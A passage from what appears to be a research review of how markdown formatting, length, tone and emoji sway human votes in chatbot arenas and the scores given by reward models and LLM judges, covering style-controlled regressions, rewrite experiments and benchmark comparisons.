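Huang and colleagues also fitted the arena's style-controlled regression, with the same four features and ratio formula as in 2024. They fitted it twice because there was a second round of voting after the agents trained new versions of their chatbots.

| Feature | First round | Second round | 95% interval, first round | 95% interval, second round |
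|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 0.242 to 0.559 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.118 to 0.485 | 0.065 to 0.366 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | −0.190 to 0.174 | −0.016 to 0.252 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.030 to 0.445 | −0.162 to 0.164 |

Both rounds suggest that these voters cared about lists. The first also suggests that they cared about bold text and perhaps not about length, while the second suggests that they cared about length but not bold text. The intervals are wide because the regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes. For both length and bold text, the change between rounds is about 1.7 times its standard error, so sampling noise could plausibly explain either change.

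The sum of the four coefficients changes much less between rounds than the individual coefficients do. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on all four features gains 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, which gives it a 66 or 67 percent chance of winning when the models are equally strong. One would expect this stability when a regression divides credit among related features. If it gives too much to bold in one sample, it gives too little to length or lists, and the errors partly cancel in the sum. It is fairly safe to say that these voters favoured long answers with a lot of markup, but the results don't reliably show which of those features they favoured.

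The same sum using the arena's published coefficients from 2024 is 0.32, or a 58 percent chance of winning. Style seems to have counted for more in the small arena, but a standard deviation there covers the difference between a one-line reply and a full page, so the two totals describe different pairs of answers.

### Emoji and tone

Chatbots became noticeably more cheerful in early 2025, and the arena's staff checked whether this helped them win votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post from April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to judge only the chatbot's manner, not the subject. They then added the tones and the number of emoji to the style-controlled regression.

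| Tone | Coefficient | Share of battles won against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

Voters preferred friendly answers to neutral ones and neutral ones to mildly negative ones. Very negative answers did surprisingly well. The post suggests that this was because users had asked for an insult or a joke at their own expense and voted for the chatbot that provided one.

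Tone looks more important in the table's percentages than in the coefficients. The percentages are raw, so they also reflect a cheerful answer's greater length, its formatting and the better model that wrote it. In the same regression, length had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times that of any tone. The effect of tone also overlaps with those of length and markdown. When Chen and colleagues removed these two and kept only tone and emoji, the coefficient for very positive answers rose from 0.029 to 0.042 and the one for neutral answers fell from −0.026 to −0.046.

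Emoji had practically no association with winning (−0.004), but in the French arena they went with 3.3 percent higher odds of winning, even after controlling for the other features in the regression. The French study did not measure tone, and answers with emoji are usually also friendly, so friendliness may explain some of the higher odds. The kind of request also seems to matter, since emoji in the French study went with 11.5 percent higher odds for writing tasks and 0.9 percent higher odds for explanations.

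### Inferring the voters' reasons

All these studies count features chosen in advance. Two others started from the votes and looked for what distinguishes winning answers.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 English-language Chatbot Arena battles, each with one prompt and a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o both answers and the user's choice, and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 different phrases, which they merged into 21 categories. Clarity appeared in 48 percent of the battles, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent. Most battles had two reasons. Organisation, the category that includes list structure, appeared in only 3 percent.

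The results fit the length figures. Thoroughness is a common reason to prefer a long answer, and conciseness is a less common reason to prefer a short one. The longer answer wins on average, but a sizeable minority of votes may go to the shorter one because it is concise. The low figure for organisation is harder to interpret. A well-placed header makes an answer clearer, so GPT-4o could easily have classed it as clarity, and that category includes the phrase "Contextual and Organizational Clarity".

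These reasons are guesses by a language model, GPT-4o. To check them, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed battles to 50 people, told them which answer had won, and asked them to choose likely reasons from a list. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time. Their agreement makes the reasons plausible, but these people had not cast the original votes, so it doesn't confirm what influenced the voters. They may have agreed with GPT-4o only because people and language models share the same ideas about why someone would like an answer. If a voter skimmed both answers and chose the neater one, this method would miss that reason unless GPT-4o also guessed it.

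In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified differences from the answers themselves instead of guessing why people preferred one over the other. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder used the results to learn 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model then looked at examples and described each kind in words. Finally, a regression measured how each kind goes with winning when the two answers have the same number of words. The researchers left out prompts with a single correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions.

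The network found a difference that the language model described as the use of headings, lists and bold text. No one had specified this feature in advance. It occurred in 45 percent of the arena data and was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. The regression controlled only for length, so both figures also reflect other differences between the models that wrote the answers. In the French data, not controlling for the model more than doubled the coefficient for bold.

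The result for refusals also affects how to read the other studies. A refusal is usually a short paragraph without lists or headers. When a chatbot that helps beats one that refuses, a regression that doesn't control for refusals attributes part of the win to length and markup. Movva and colleagues found refusals in 16 percent of the arena data, which is enough to affect these estimates.

### Why the leading feature differs between arenas

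Length had by far the largest coefficient in the arena's 2024 results. In the French arena, bold text ranks above length, and in the first round of RSI Arena, both lists and bold do. A change in voters' tastes is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 2024 arena's coefficients had barely changed by April 2025, when Chen and colleagues found 0.238 for length, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold.

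The published numbers are in different units. The 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 is on the log-odds scale and corresponds to 28 percent higher odds. Even as a percentage, it measures a different comparison from the French figures, because it is based on a ratio of lengths instead of a plain difference. *What Wins a Vote?* warns that its coefficients are not numerically comparable with those of 2024.

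The choice of formula matters because extra length helps short answers more than long ones. When the French study split battles by answer length, greater length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning in the shorter half and 6.3 percent higher odds in the longer half. Typical answers have nearly 700 tokens, so many of the largest plain differences occur between long answers, where voters care least about them, which lowers the overall coefficient. The ratio formula accounts for this, so it tends to show a larger effect of length.

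The choice of which other features to include alongside length matters at least as much. The French regression with formatting and length but no language features is the closest to the 2024 version, and length had the largest coefficient in it, as in 2024. Length fell behind bold only when the word ratio and the other language features were added and accounted for part of the effect previously attributed to length. So the two arenas' results differ much less than their headline figures suggest.

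Standardizing adds another complication, because a coefficient per standard deviation depends on both how strongly voters react to a feature and how often answers differ in it. Suppose having bold text when the opponent has none always adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, which gives a 57 percent chance of winning between equal models. If 4 percent of battles have such a difference, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the coefficient is 0.06. If 64 percent do, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the coefficient is 0.24, four times as large even though voters react to bold text just as strongly.

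Something similar probably happened with bold text. At most 12 percent of the early battles that Zhang and colleagues counted could have had any bold text in either answer. Current chatbots use bold far more, so voters now have many more chances to choose between an answer with it and one without. This explanation is incomplete, since the arena's coefficient for bold was still tiny in April 2025.

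The strength of the competing models also matters. In French battles, lists were associated with 13.8 percent higher odds of winning between models with low ratings, but 5.4 percent lower odds between highly rated models. When one answer is muddled, a list may be a sign that the other is clearer. Good models can all organise an answer, so a list may just break up an explanation that reads better as prose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the ratings come from the same votes. Still, a leaderboard's style coefficients could change when it drops its weakest models, even if its voters stay the same.

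The voters also differ. Scale AI reports that 89 percent of its users have a college degree, their median age is 31, and 65 percent write in English. RSI Arena drew partly on people attending a research conference, and the French arena drew on a French-speaking public that it does not describe further. Tastes can vary a great deal between such groups. Movva and colleagues compared seven sets of human preferences and found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the paid annotators behind two other sets marked them down.

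Language may also affect the results, but none of these studies can isolate its effect, because the French votes also differ from the English ones in voters, models, dates and method. A fairer test would fit the same regression, with identical features and scaling, to the French government's votes and to the French-language votes on Arena.

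## Do voters respond to formatting itself, or to quality that comes with it?

Voters may choose an answer with headers and bold text because the formatting makes it look better than it is. If so, the preference is a bias, and style control removes it. But the votes may instead reward quality, either because better answers tend to be longer and better organised or because clear layout itself helps people find what they need. In that case, style control lowers scores that models earned.

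Voters who care only about quality can appear to prefer certain formatting. Li and colleagues named step-by-step reasoning as a possible confounder, an unmeasured factor that affects both an answer's style and its chance of winning. Suppose models get a maths question right 80 percent of the time when they write out numbered steps and 60 percent of the time when they answer directly. Voters care only about correctness and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Only the step-by-step answer is right in 32 percent of battles, only the direct answer is right in 12 percent, and voters choose at random in the other 56 percent. The step-by-step answer therefore wins 60 percent of the time, a lead of about 70 points on the leaderboard's scale. Because it is also longer and contains a list, a regression that does not include correctness could attribute all 70 points to length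 and lists.

An experiment can separate the effect of presentation from that of content by giving people the same content presented in two ways. If their choices still differ, the presentation caused the difference. This result alone doesn't show whether the presentation helped or misled them.

### The same answer, rewritten

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to such an experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to rewrite each answer to be longer, more structured, or heavier in jargon while keeping the rest the same.

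A language model told to change one feature of a response usually makes other edits too, such as smoothing a clumsy sentence or dropping a caveat. People who compared the original with the rewrite would be judging those edits as well. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewrites with each other. Since GPT-4o edited both versions, the other edits it tends to make should affect them about equally.

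Paid participants in the United States and Britain then compared the versions. Each pair got three judgements, and the majority decided.

| Feature added | Pairs with a clear majority | Majority chose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 95 | about 90% |
| Length | 89 | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% |

The figure for structure is approximate because the paper only describes it as equal to the 89.5 percent that the researchers measured for a group of reward models.

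Majority votes exaggerate individual preferences. If each judge independently picked the structured version 80 percent of the time, majorities of three would pick it 90 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the majority figure for length corresponds to individuals picking the longer version about 39 percent of the time. Arenas record individual votes, so it is fairer to compare their results with 80 and 39 percent. The judges also agreed with each other much more often about structure. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three chose the same version in about 40 of the 95 structure pairs, but in only about 14 of the 89 length pairs.

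Participants preferred an organised version of what was meant to be the same answer by a wide margin, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the good content that accompanies formatting. Longer answers lost in this study, although they usually win in arenas. GPT-4o had been told to add words and nothing else, so most of the extra length was padding, whereas a longer answer in an arena often has more content. Much of the arena's length advantage may therefore come from what the extra words contain.

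The study is an imperfect test of markdown. "Structure" covers any kind of organisation, and one of the paper's examples only numbers the items within a sentence, so the result does not separate lists from headers or bold text. The instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made them notice layout more than a voter would. Participants also had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more closely than most arena voters. A voter in a hurry might still take length as a sign of effort.

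The rewrites also changed some of the content. In the paper's example of lengthening, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. These additions should have helped the longer version, although they also made it harder to read. For the second rewrite in the structure test, the appendix prints the flattery test's instruction to remove flattery, which is probably a copying error. If the researchers did use that instruction, the "plain" answers may have kept much of their structure.

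### Answers with planted errors

Another approach, which Wu and Aji (2023) took in *Style Over Substance*, is to make the content worse on purpose and see whether people mind. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, some correct and some with factual, spelling or grammatical errors, in about 50 or 100 words. They checked the answers by hand and edited any that did not fit the plan. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the study calls experts, judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings on the chess scale that arenas use.

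| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd and the experts favored longer answers about equally, but the experts penalized errors far more. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Adding major errors lowered the rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. As a result, the crowd rated a long answer full of serious errors 55 points above a short correct one, which implies that the long answer would win 58 percent of the time. The experts rated the short correct answer 137 points higher, which implies that it would win 69 percent of the time. The expert ratings are rough, since some versions appeared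 in only 28 expert comparisons.

The errors were obvious. One answer about stress advised drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but they were not required to spend that time reading.

Wu and Aji also asked judges to compare answers on accuracy alone. Crowd workers gave nearly the same score to short correct answers (963 points) and short answers with several major errors (955). This suggests that they missed the errors, rather than noticing them and deciding that length mattered more.

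People preferred longer answers in *Style Over Substance* but shorter ones in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A 100-word answer can hold more advice than a 50-word answer, whereas a padded answer holds little more than the original. The results could both be explained if people want more information and dislike padding, but many do not check whether the information is true. Longer answers would then win when they seem more informative. Often they would be better, but sometimes the extra information would be false.

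Citations can create the same illusion, persuading readers who never follow them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and found that the number of citations influenced users' preferences even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them.

### How carefully do arena voters read?

Arena voters ask their own questions, so they may care more about the answers than crowd workers, who are paid to judge strangers' questions. But nobody checks the voters' work. Surge AI, which sells data labelling to AI developers, argues that arena voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headers and emoji. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one, the voter chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the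 area.

Surge AI sells an alternative to free votes, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that they are worthless. It gives no measurements to support its two-second figure, and it does not explain how it chose the 500 votes or who judged them again. The 52 percent disagreement rate is also hard to take at face value. If Surge AI and the voters each picked one of two answers, coin tosses would produce disagreement half the time, so a rate of 52 percent would mean that the votes contain no information. But the French arena's votes produce a ranking that broadly agrees with tests of ability, which random votes could not do. The rate is weaker evidence against the votes if it includes ties, on which two careful people could easily differ.

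The milder claim, that many voters miss errors, has better support. In Wu and Aji's study, agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mechanical Turk workers may be worse judges than arena voters, but if they missed such crude errors, it's plausible that arena voters overlook subtler ones.

Arena has publicly responded to the problem by measuring accuracy separately. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with the correctness of the claims in a model's answers, checked against credible internet sources. Readers have to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated.

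That finding partly supports the critics, since a high place in the ordinary ranking does little to guarantee accuracy, but it does not show that voters ignore errors. Arena points out that a chatbot can score perfectly on factuality by refusing to give an informative answer, and voters have good reason to mark that down. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, an earlier reply to another critique, described the company's mission as truthful and scientific evaluation grounded in real-world uses. Accuracy is presumably part of what makes an answer useful in practice, though not all of it.

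The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that people struggle to judge someone cleverer than themselves, so even voters who aren't lazy may fall back on style once chatbots reach that level. If so, formatting should matter most in battles between the strongest models. The French data show no such trend. Bold text was associated with 20.3 percent higher odds of winning in battles between low-rated models and 13.5 percent higher odds between high-rated ones. For headers, the increase was slightly larger between high-rated models than between low-rated ones (13.7 against 10.5 percent), but close to zero between mid-rated ones.

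### Does style control bring rankings closer to benchmarks?

If formatting distorts the votes, removing its effect might bring a ranking closer to the results of tests that do not use votes. *What Wins a Vote?* compared the French arena's rankings with seven benchmarks. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The others test skills such as mathematics, science and coding. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the arena and the benchmark rank the models in the same order.

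| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting-controlled ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 |

The controlled ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven. None of the differences is statistically clear, and the seven results are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows. Controlling for length and language as well lowered the correlation with the Epoch index further, to 0.635. The controlled ranking agreed slightly better with the larger Arena's rankings in all four comparisons, but these differences could also be due to chance.

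These results don't support the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability, but they also don't show that formatting is a sign of quality. If the developers with the most capable models also train them to format the most, a purely superficial taste for bold text would favour those models. Style control would then remove a real bias but make the ranking match the benchmarks less closely. Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from a chatbot, so a ranking could become a better measure of helpfulness without matching them more closely.

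Highly rated models use more formatting. In the French arena, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating and 0.46 with its style-controlled rating. Some correlation remains after style control perhaps because developers of strong models also favour rich layouts. But both ratings come from the same votes, so they can't show whether voters responded to the formatting, the content or both.

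The French arena's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default, shows how far the adjustment can move a model. *What Wins a Vote?* recorded these ranks on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Raw rank | Style-controlled rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable at the top because it puts GPT-5.3 above Mistral Medium, as they would expect from other rankings and OpenAI's reputation. Anyone who accepts the adjustment for that reason is no longer using the arena as independent evidence. The rest of the list fits expectations less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch index (154.90 to 140.33), yet the adjustment moves it from 10 places below Flash to 15. The study could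 not match GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium to the index, so its benchmark comparison does not test the two largest moves.

The method also produces large rating changes whenever models differ greatly in style. In the study's own regression, the change in a model's rating has a correlation of −0.98 with its average use of formatting, so the adjustment moves models almost exactly according to how much they format. The same would happen with any feature that helps to win votes. If an analyst controlled for the number of correct facts in each answer, the most informative models would fall a long way, but this would not correct an error in their ratings.

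How far a model moves in the ranking also depends on which features the regression controls for. On the study's dataset, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places, from 45th to 27th, when the regression controlled only for formatting, and 43 places when it also controlled for length and language. Because neither result establishes the model's correct rank, *What Wins a Vote?* recommends that arenas publish raw and controlled rankings together and describe what the adjustment removes.

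### Shared standards and private tastes

The argument so far has treated formatting as either good or bad for everyone. Voters may instead disagree about it. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025) applied a method that economists use for products such as cars, where nearly every buyer wants reliability but only some want a sports car. He used English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In his model, the value that voter $i$ gets from model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ is

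$$U_{ipm} = \beta^R_i(p) \cdot X_{pm} + \beta^L_i(p) \cdot X_m + \xi_m + \varepsilon_{ipm}$$

Here $X_{pm}$ describes how that answer is presented, including its length, formatting, readability and tone. $X_m$ describes the model's capabilities, chiefly its benchmark scores, and $\xi_m$ stands for any quality of the model that $X_m$ leaves out. The last term is random variation. The voter picks the answer with the higher value, or "both are bad" if neither is good enough. The weights $\beta^R$ and $\beta^L$ can differ between prompts and between people, whereas ordinary style control uses one weight per feature for everybody.

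The estimates give an average weight for each characteristic and a standard deviation that describes how much voters differ. Caoui assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, which makes it possible to calculate the share of voters who like each characteristic:

| Characteristic | Average weight | Standard deviation between voters | Share who like more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.341 | 0.075 | nearly all |
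| Length | 0.694 | 1.098 | 74% |
| Having a table | 0.207 | 0.852 | 60% |
| Bold text | 0.103 | 0.680 | 56% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.031 | 0.297 | 54% |

Voters agree that they want a more capable model, but they are almost evenly split on bold text and bulleted lists. A small average preference for bold can come from many people who like it and nearly as many who don't. Style control subtracts the average, which is the wrong amount for most individual voters. The exact shares are uncertain because the data contain only about 1.5 battles per user or session, too few to reveal much about any one person's habits, and because the estimated spread relies heavily on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve.

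The model's estimates also show that formatting helped most when people asked for information or practical guidance. Tables added little to writing tasks and sometimes made the answer less attractive. The French study found a similar pattern for code blocks, which were associated with more wins on coding prompts and fewer on writing prompts. If voters simply liked how formatting looked, it should help everywhere, so its helping mainly where it has a purpose is some of the better evidence that people value it because it is useful.

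Economists usually count whatever people choose as a benefit to them, so Caoui's model treats even a vote for a confident, well-formatted error as a gain for the voter. By this standard, Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence produced 61 percent of the average user's gain from chatbots between 2024 and 2025, and that changes in presentation produced the other 39 percent. For practical guidance, presentation's share was 44 to 47 percent. These shares depend on whether length counts as presentation. Caoui counts it that way in his main analysis, but warns that its weight probably also reflects completeness, since a full answer to a complicated question needs more words.

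### Layout as a guide for the reader

Educational psychologists have tested whether layout helps people learn. They call headings, emphasis and pointers "signalling" when these draw attention to important material without adding to it. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which signalling on average helped people remember material and apply it to new problems, and reduced the mental effort they reported. This supports the view that clear layout has value of its own, although learning from a textbook is different from choosing between two chatbots.

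The French study uses the idea to explain why bold text is much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. After one pair of answers, a voter knows little about the models, so a layout that makes the main points visible may strongly influence the vote. After several turns, the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions, responds to corrections and keeps track of the discussion, and can weigh this better evidence against layout. The association with winning declines much less for vocabulary variety, which is not visible at a glance, and this fits the explanation.

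This prediction does not come from the meta-analysis, though. Its closest test was whether signalling helps people less when they already know the subject, and it found no such difference. That result neither supports nor refutes the idea, because knowing a subject isn't the same as having seen more of a chatbot. The pattern could also reflect differences between users who continue a conversation and those who vote immediately.

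### The experiment that would decide

Arena does not appear to have published any of the randomized trials of length and markdown that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. When Arena extended style control to tone in April 2025, it wrote that its analysis "remains observational". The research posts it listed from November 2025 to November 2026 cover topics such as factuality, LLM judges and coding agents. None has a title that mentions a trial of length or markdown, and the only one with causal evaluation in its title is about agents.

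An arena could run such a trial during ordinary battles. It would pick one of the two answers at random and remove its bold text and headers without changing the words. The other answer would keep its formatting. Because the choice is random, differences in quality between the models would cancel out over many battles. If formatting had no effect, the formatted answers would win half the time. If they really won 54 percent of battles that have a winner, about 1,200 such battles would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a true rate of 51 percent would take nearly 20,000, which is still manageable for a site with millions of users.

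Bold text suits this design best, because removing it leaves a normal sentence. Lists are harder to test, because removing the bullets leaves a string of fragments that an editor would have to turn into prose. Length is harder still, because an answer can't be made longer without adding something. A trial would need one version with padding and another with extra information.

The trial would show how many votes formatting itself wins, if any. If the effect were much smaller than the style coefficient, the coefficient must also reflect quality that accompanies formatting, and style control removes too much. If the two matched, confounding would be a minor problem, but the formatting could still be helpful or misleading.

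Researchers could separate those possibilities by combining the trial with planted errors like Wu and Aji's. If formatting is useful, it should help voters find the correct answer more often, but if it is misleading, it should win votes for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Repeating the trial after several turns would also test the idea about layout cues, which predicts that removing the formatting will matter less by then.

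## Do reward models and LLM judges learn the style preference, and can it be removed?

It is easy to test whether formatting affects the scores given by LLM judges and by reward models, which developers train to predict human choices. Researchers can submit the same answer with and without bold text and compare the two scores. Arena does not appear to have published a controlled experiment like this on its voters. Most of the reward models and judges tested favour formatted answers. It is harder to tell whether they copied this preference from people or exaggerated it, and that affects how much of it a developer should want to remove.

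### How formatting gets into a score

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. The network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, $h$, and the new last layer, called the reward head, combines them into one score:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, and normally the rest of the network, to match the recorded choices. Formatting can raise the score if it helps predict those choices.

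In the earlier maths example, voters care only about correctness, and the answer with numbered steps wins 60 percent of battles because it is right more often. A reward model that can check the maths learns to score correct answers higher, and using the list as well wouldn't improve its predictions. A model that cannot check the maths predicts the votes best by adding about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40, to the score of every answer with a list, including wrong ones.

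Formatting is a convenient shortcut because a network can easily detect the asterisks that mark bold text, whereas checking a claim takes knowledge. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal features that respond to markdown in reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It searched the first ten layers and found most of the strongest features in layers 1 to 3, which mainly process the surface of the text.

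### The same answer with and without the markup

Zhang and colleagues tested seven scorers on pairs of answers that differed in one pattern, with 200 pairs for each pattern. They had small open models answer Chatbot Arena prompts, picked answers that contained the pattern, and removed it to make the second version. The table shows how often each scorer chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

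| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% |

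GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic are LLM judges, and most of the others are reward models. An unbiased scorer would be within about 7 points of 50 percent, allowing for chance. Six of the seven clearly favour bold text, but their preferences for emoji and exclamation marks vary.

Zephyr is the exception for bold. It is a chatbot trained with DPO, and it can score answers because DPO treats a ratio of probabilities as a score. Its training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such specific ratings leave less room for formatting to affect the result. That is plausible, but ArmoRM also scores several qualities separately, and it chose the bold version 98 percent of the time.

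OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. Imbalances in the training data explain some of these preferences. In FsfairX's training data, exclamation marks were slightly rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones (15.4 against 15.9 percent), and FsfairX prefers answers without them. However, they were also slightly rarer in UltraFeedback's preferred answers, and Zephyr prefers answers with them.

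Formatting can also reverse an LLM judge's verdict. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two solutions to a problem about the length of a building's shadow, but it chose the other solution after Zhang and colleagues put parts of it in bold. They published two such cases as illustrations, which don't show how often these reversals happen.

A win rate of 98 percent measures how consistently a scorer prefers bold text, not how strongly. The reward model in the maths example adds 0.41 to the score of every answer with a list. It would always score an answer with a list above an otherwise identical one without, a win rate of 100 percent, even though its scores predict that only 60 percent of voters would agree. A very small bonus would produce the same win rate.

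### Copying a preference or exaggerating it

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices between their rewritten answers, which makes it possible to check whether a scorer exaggerates human preferences. On the same pairs, they tested four reward models that developers had trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, the same rate as human majorities. Their choices differed from the majority's on about 15 percent of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features in the study, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

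By this measure the reward models copied the human preference for structure, but they exaggerated other preferences. They chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, against 33.7 percent for human majorities, and the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent, against 20.9 percent.

The reward models learned that people usually like structure, but the 15 percent disagreement rate is weak evidence that they learned to recognize the exceptions. Two judges who both choose the structured version about 90 percent of the time will agree on most pairs whatever their reasons. If their exceptions were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19 percent of pairs, slightly more than the 15 percent observed.

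Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. Human majorities show the same rise from this rate to the 89.5 percent in the test, so the rise need not mean that training exaggerated the preference. Answers in the training data differ in many ways besides structure, so a plain answer often wins on content. The rewritten pairs in the test remove most of those differences, and a slight preference is then enough to decide nearly every pair. The Skywork collection also merges several datasets, some built with language models, so the 65.5 percent is not purely a human rate.

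Across all five features, reward models more often exaggerate the style preference, with structure the main exception. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

### When formatting and correctness conflict

A bonus for formatting does the most harm when it outweighs a real difference in quality. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for this with pairs of right and wrong answers. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the original answers are detailed and use markdown, and a language model rewrites each one as detailed plain text and as a short answer. The right answer has the richer style in "easy" pairs, the wrong answer has it in "hard" pairs, and both have the same style in "normal" pairs.

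The six reward models that Sun and colleagues tested chose the right answer in 88 percent of easy pairs on average, 74 percent of normal pairs and 46 percent of hard pairs. They therefore did no better than chance on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The weakest of the six, from the Tulu 3 project, scored 92 percent on easy pairs and 34 percent on hard ones. These figures combine the effects of length and markdown, since the short version differs from the other two in both length and detail.

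If reward models rely on formatting when they can't check an answer, formatting should mislead them most where errors are hard to recognise. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in five reward models tested on the hard pairs. Average accuracy was 26 percent for general chat, 32 percent for code, 41 percent for mathematics and 85 percent for safety, where the right answer may simply be to refuse a dangerous request. Voters miss errors too, so a reward model that fails on hard pairs may still predict votes accurately.

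Liu and colleagues also built a test from real votes, using 1,000 English battles from the conversations that LMArena released in 2025. In each battle, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The five reward models agreed with the voter in 32.8 percent of these battles on average. Skywork-Reward-V2, the newest of the five, agreed in 22.9 percent.

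The way the battles were selected makes low scores almost inevitable. Suppose voters choose the longer answer 65 percent of the time and nothing else about the answers predicts their choice. The most accurate possible reward model would always choose the longer answer, so it would be right in 65 percent of all battles but in none of these 1,000, which contain only the exceptions. Skywork-Reward-V2 had the second-lowest score on this test but the highest of the five on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which are scored on correctness. The low agreement shows that the reward models learned the voters' general tendency, but not that they exaggerate it.

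### What LLM judges reward

Developers often use LLM judges to decide whether a new model has improved. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether the judges' preferences track concrete measures of quality. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

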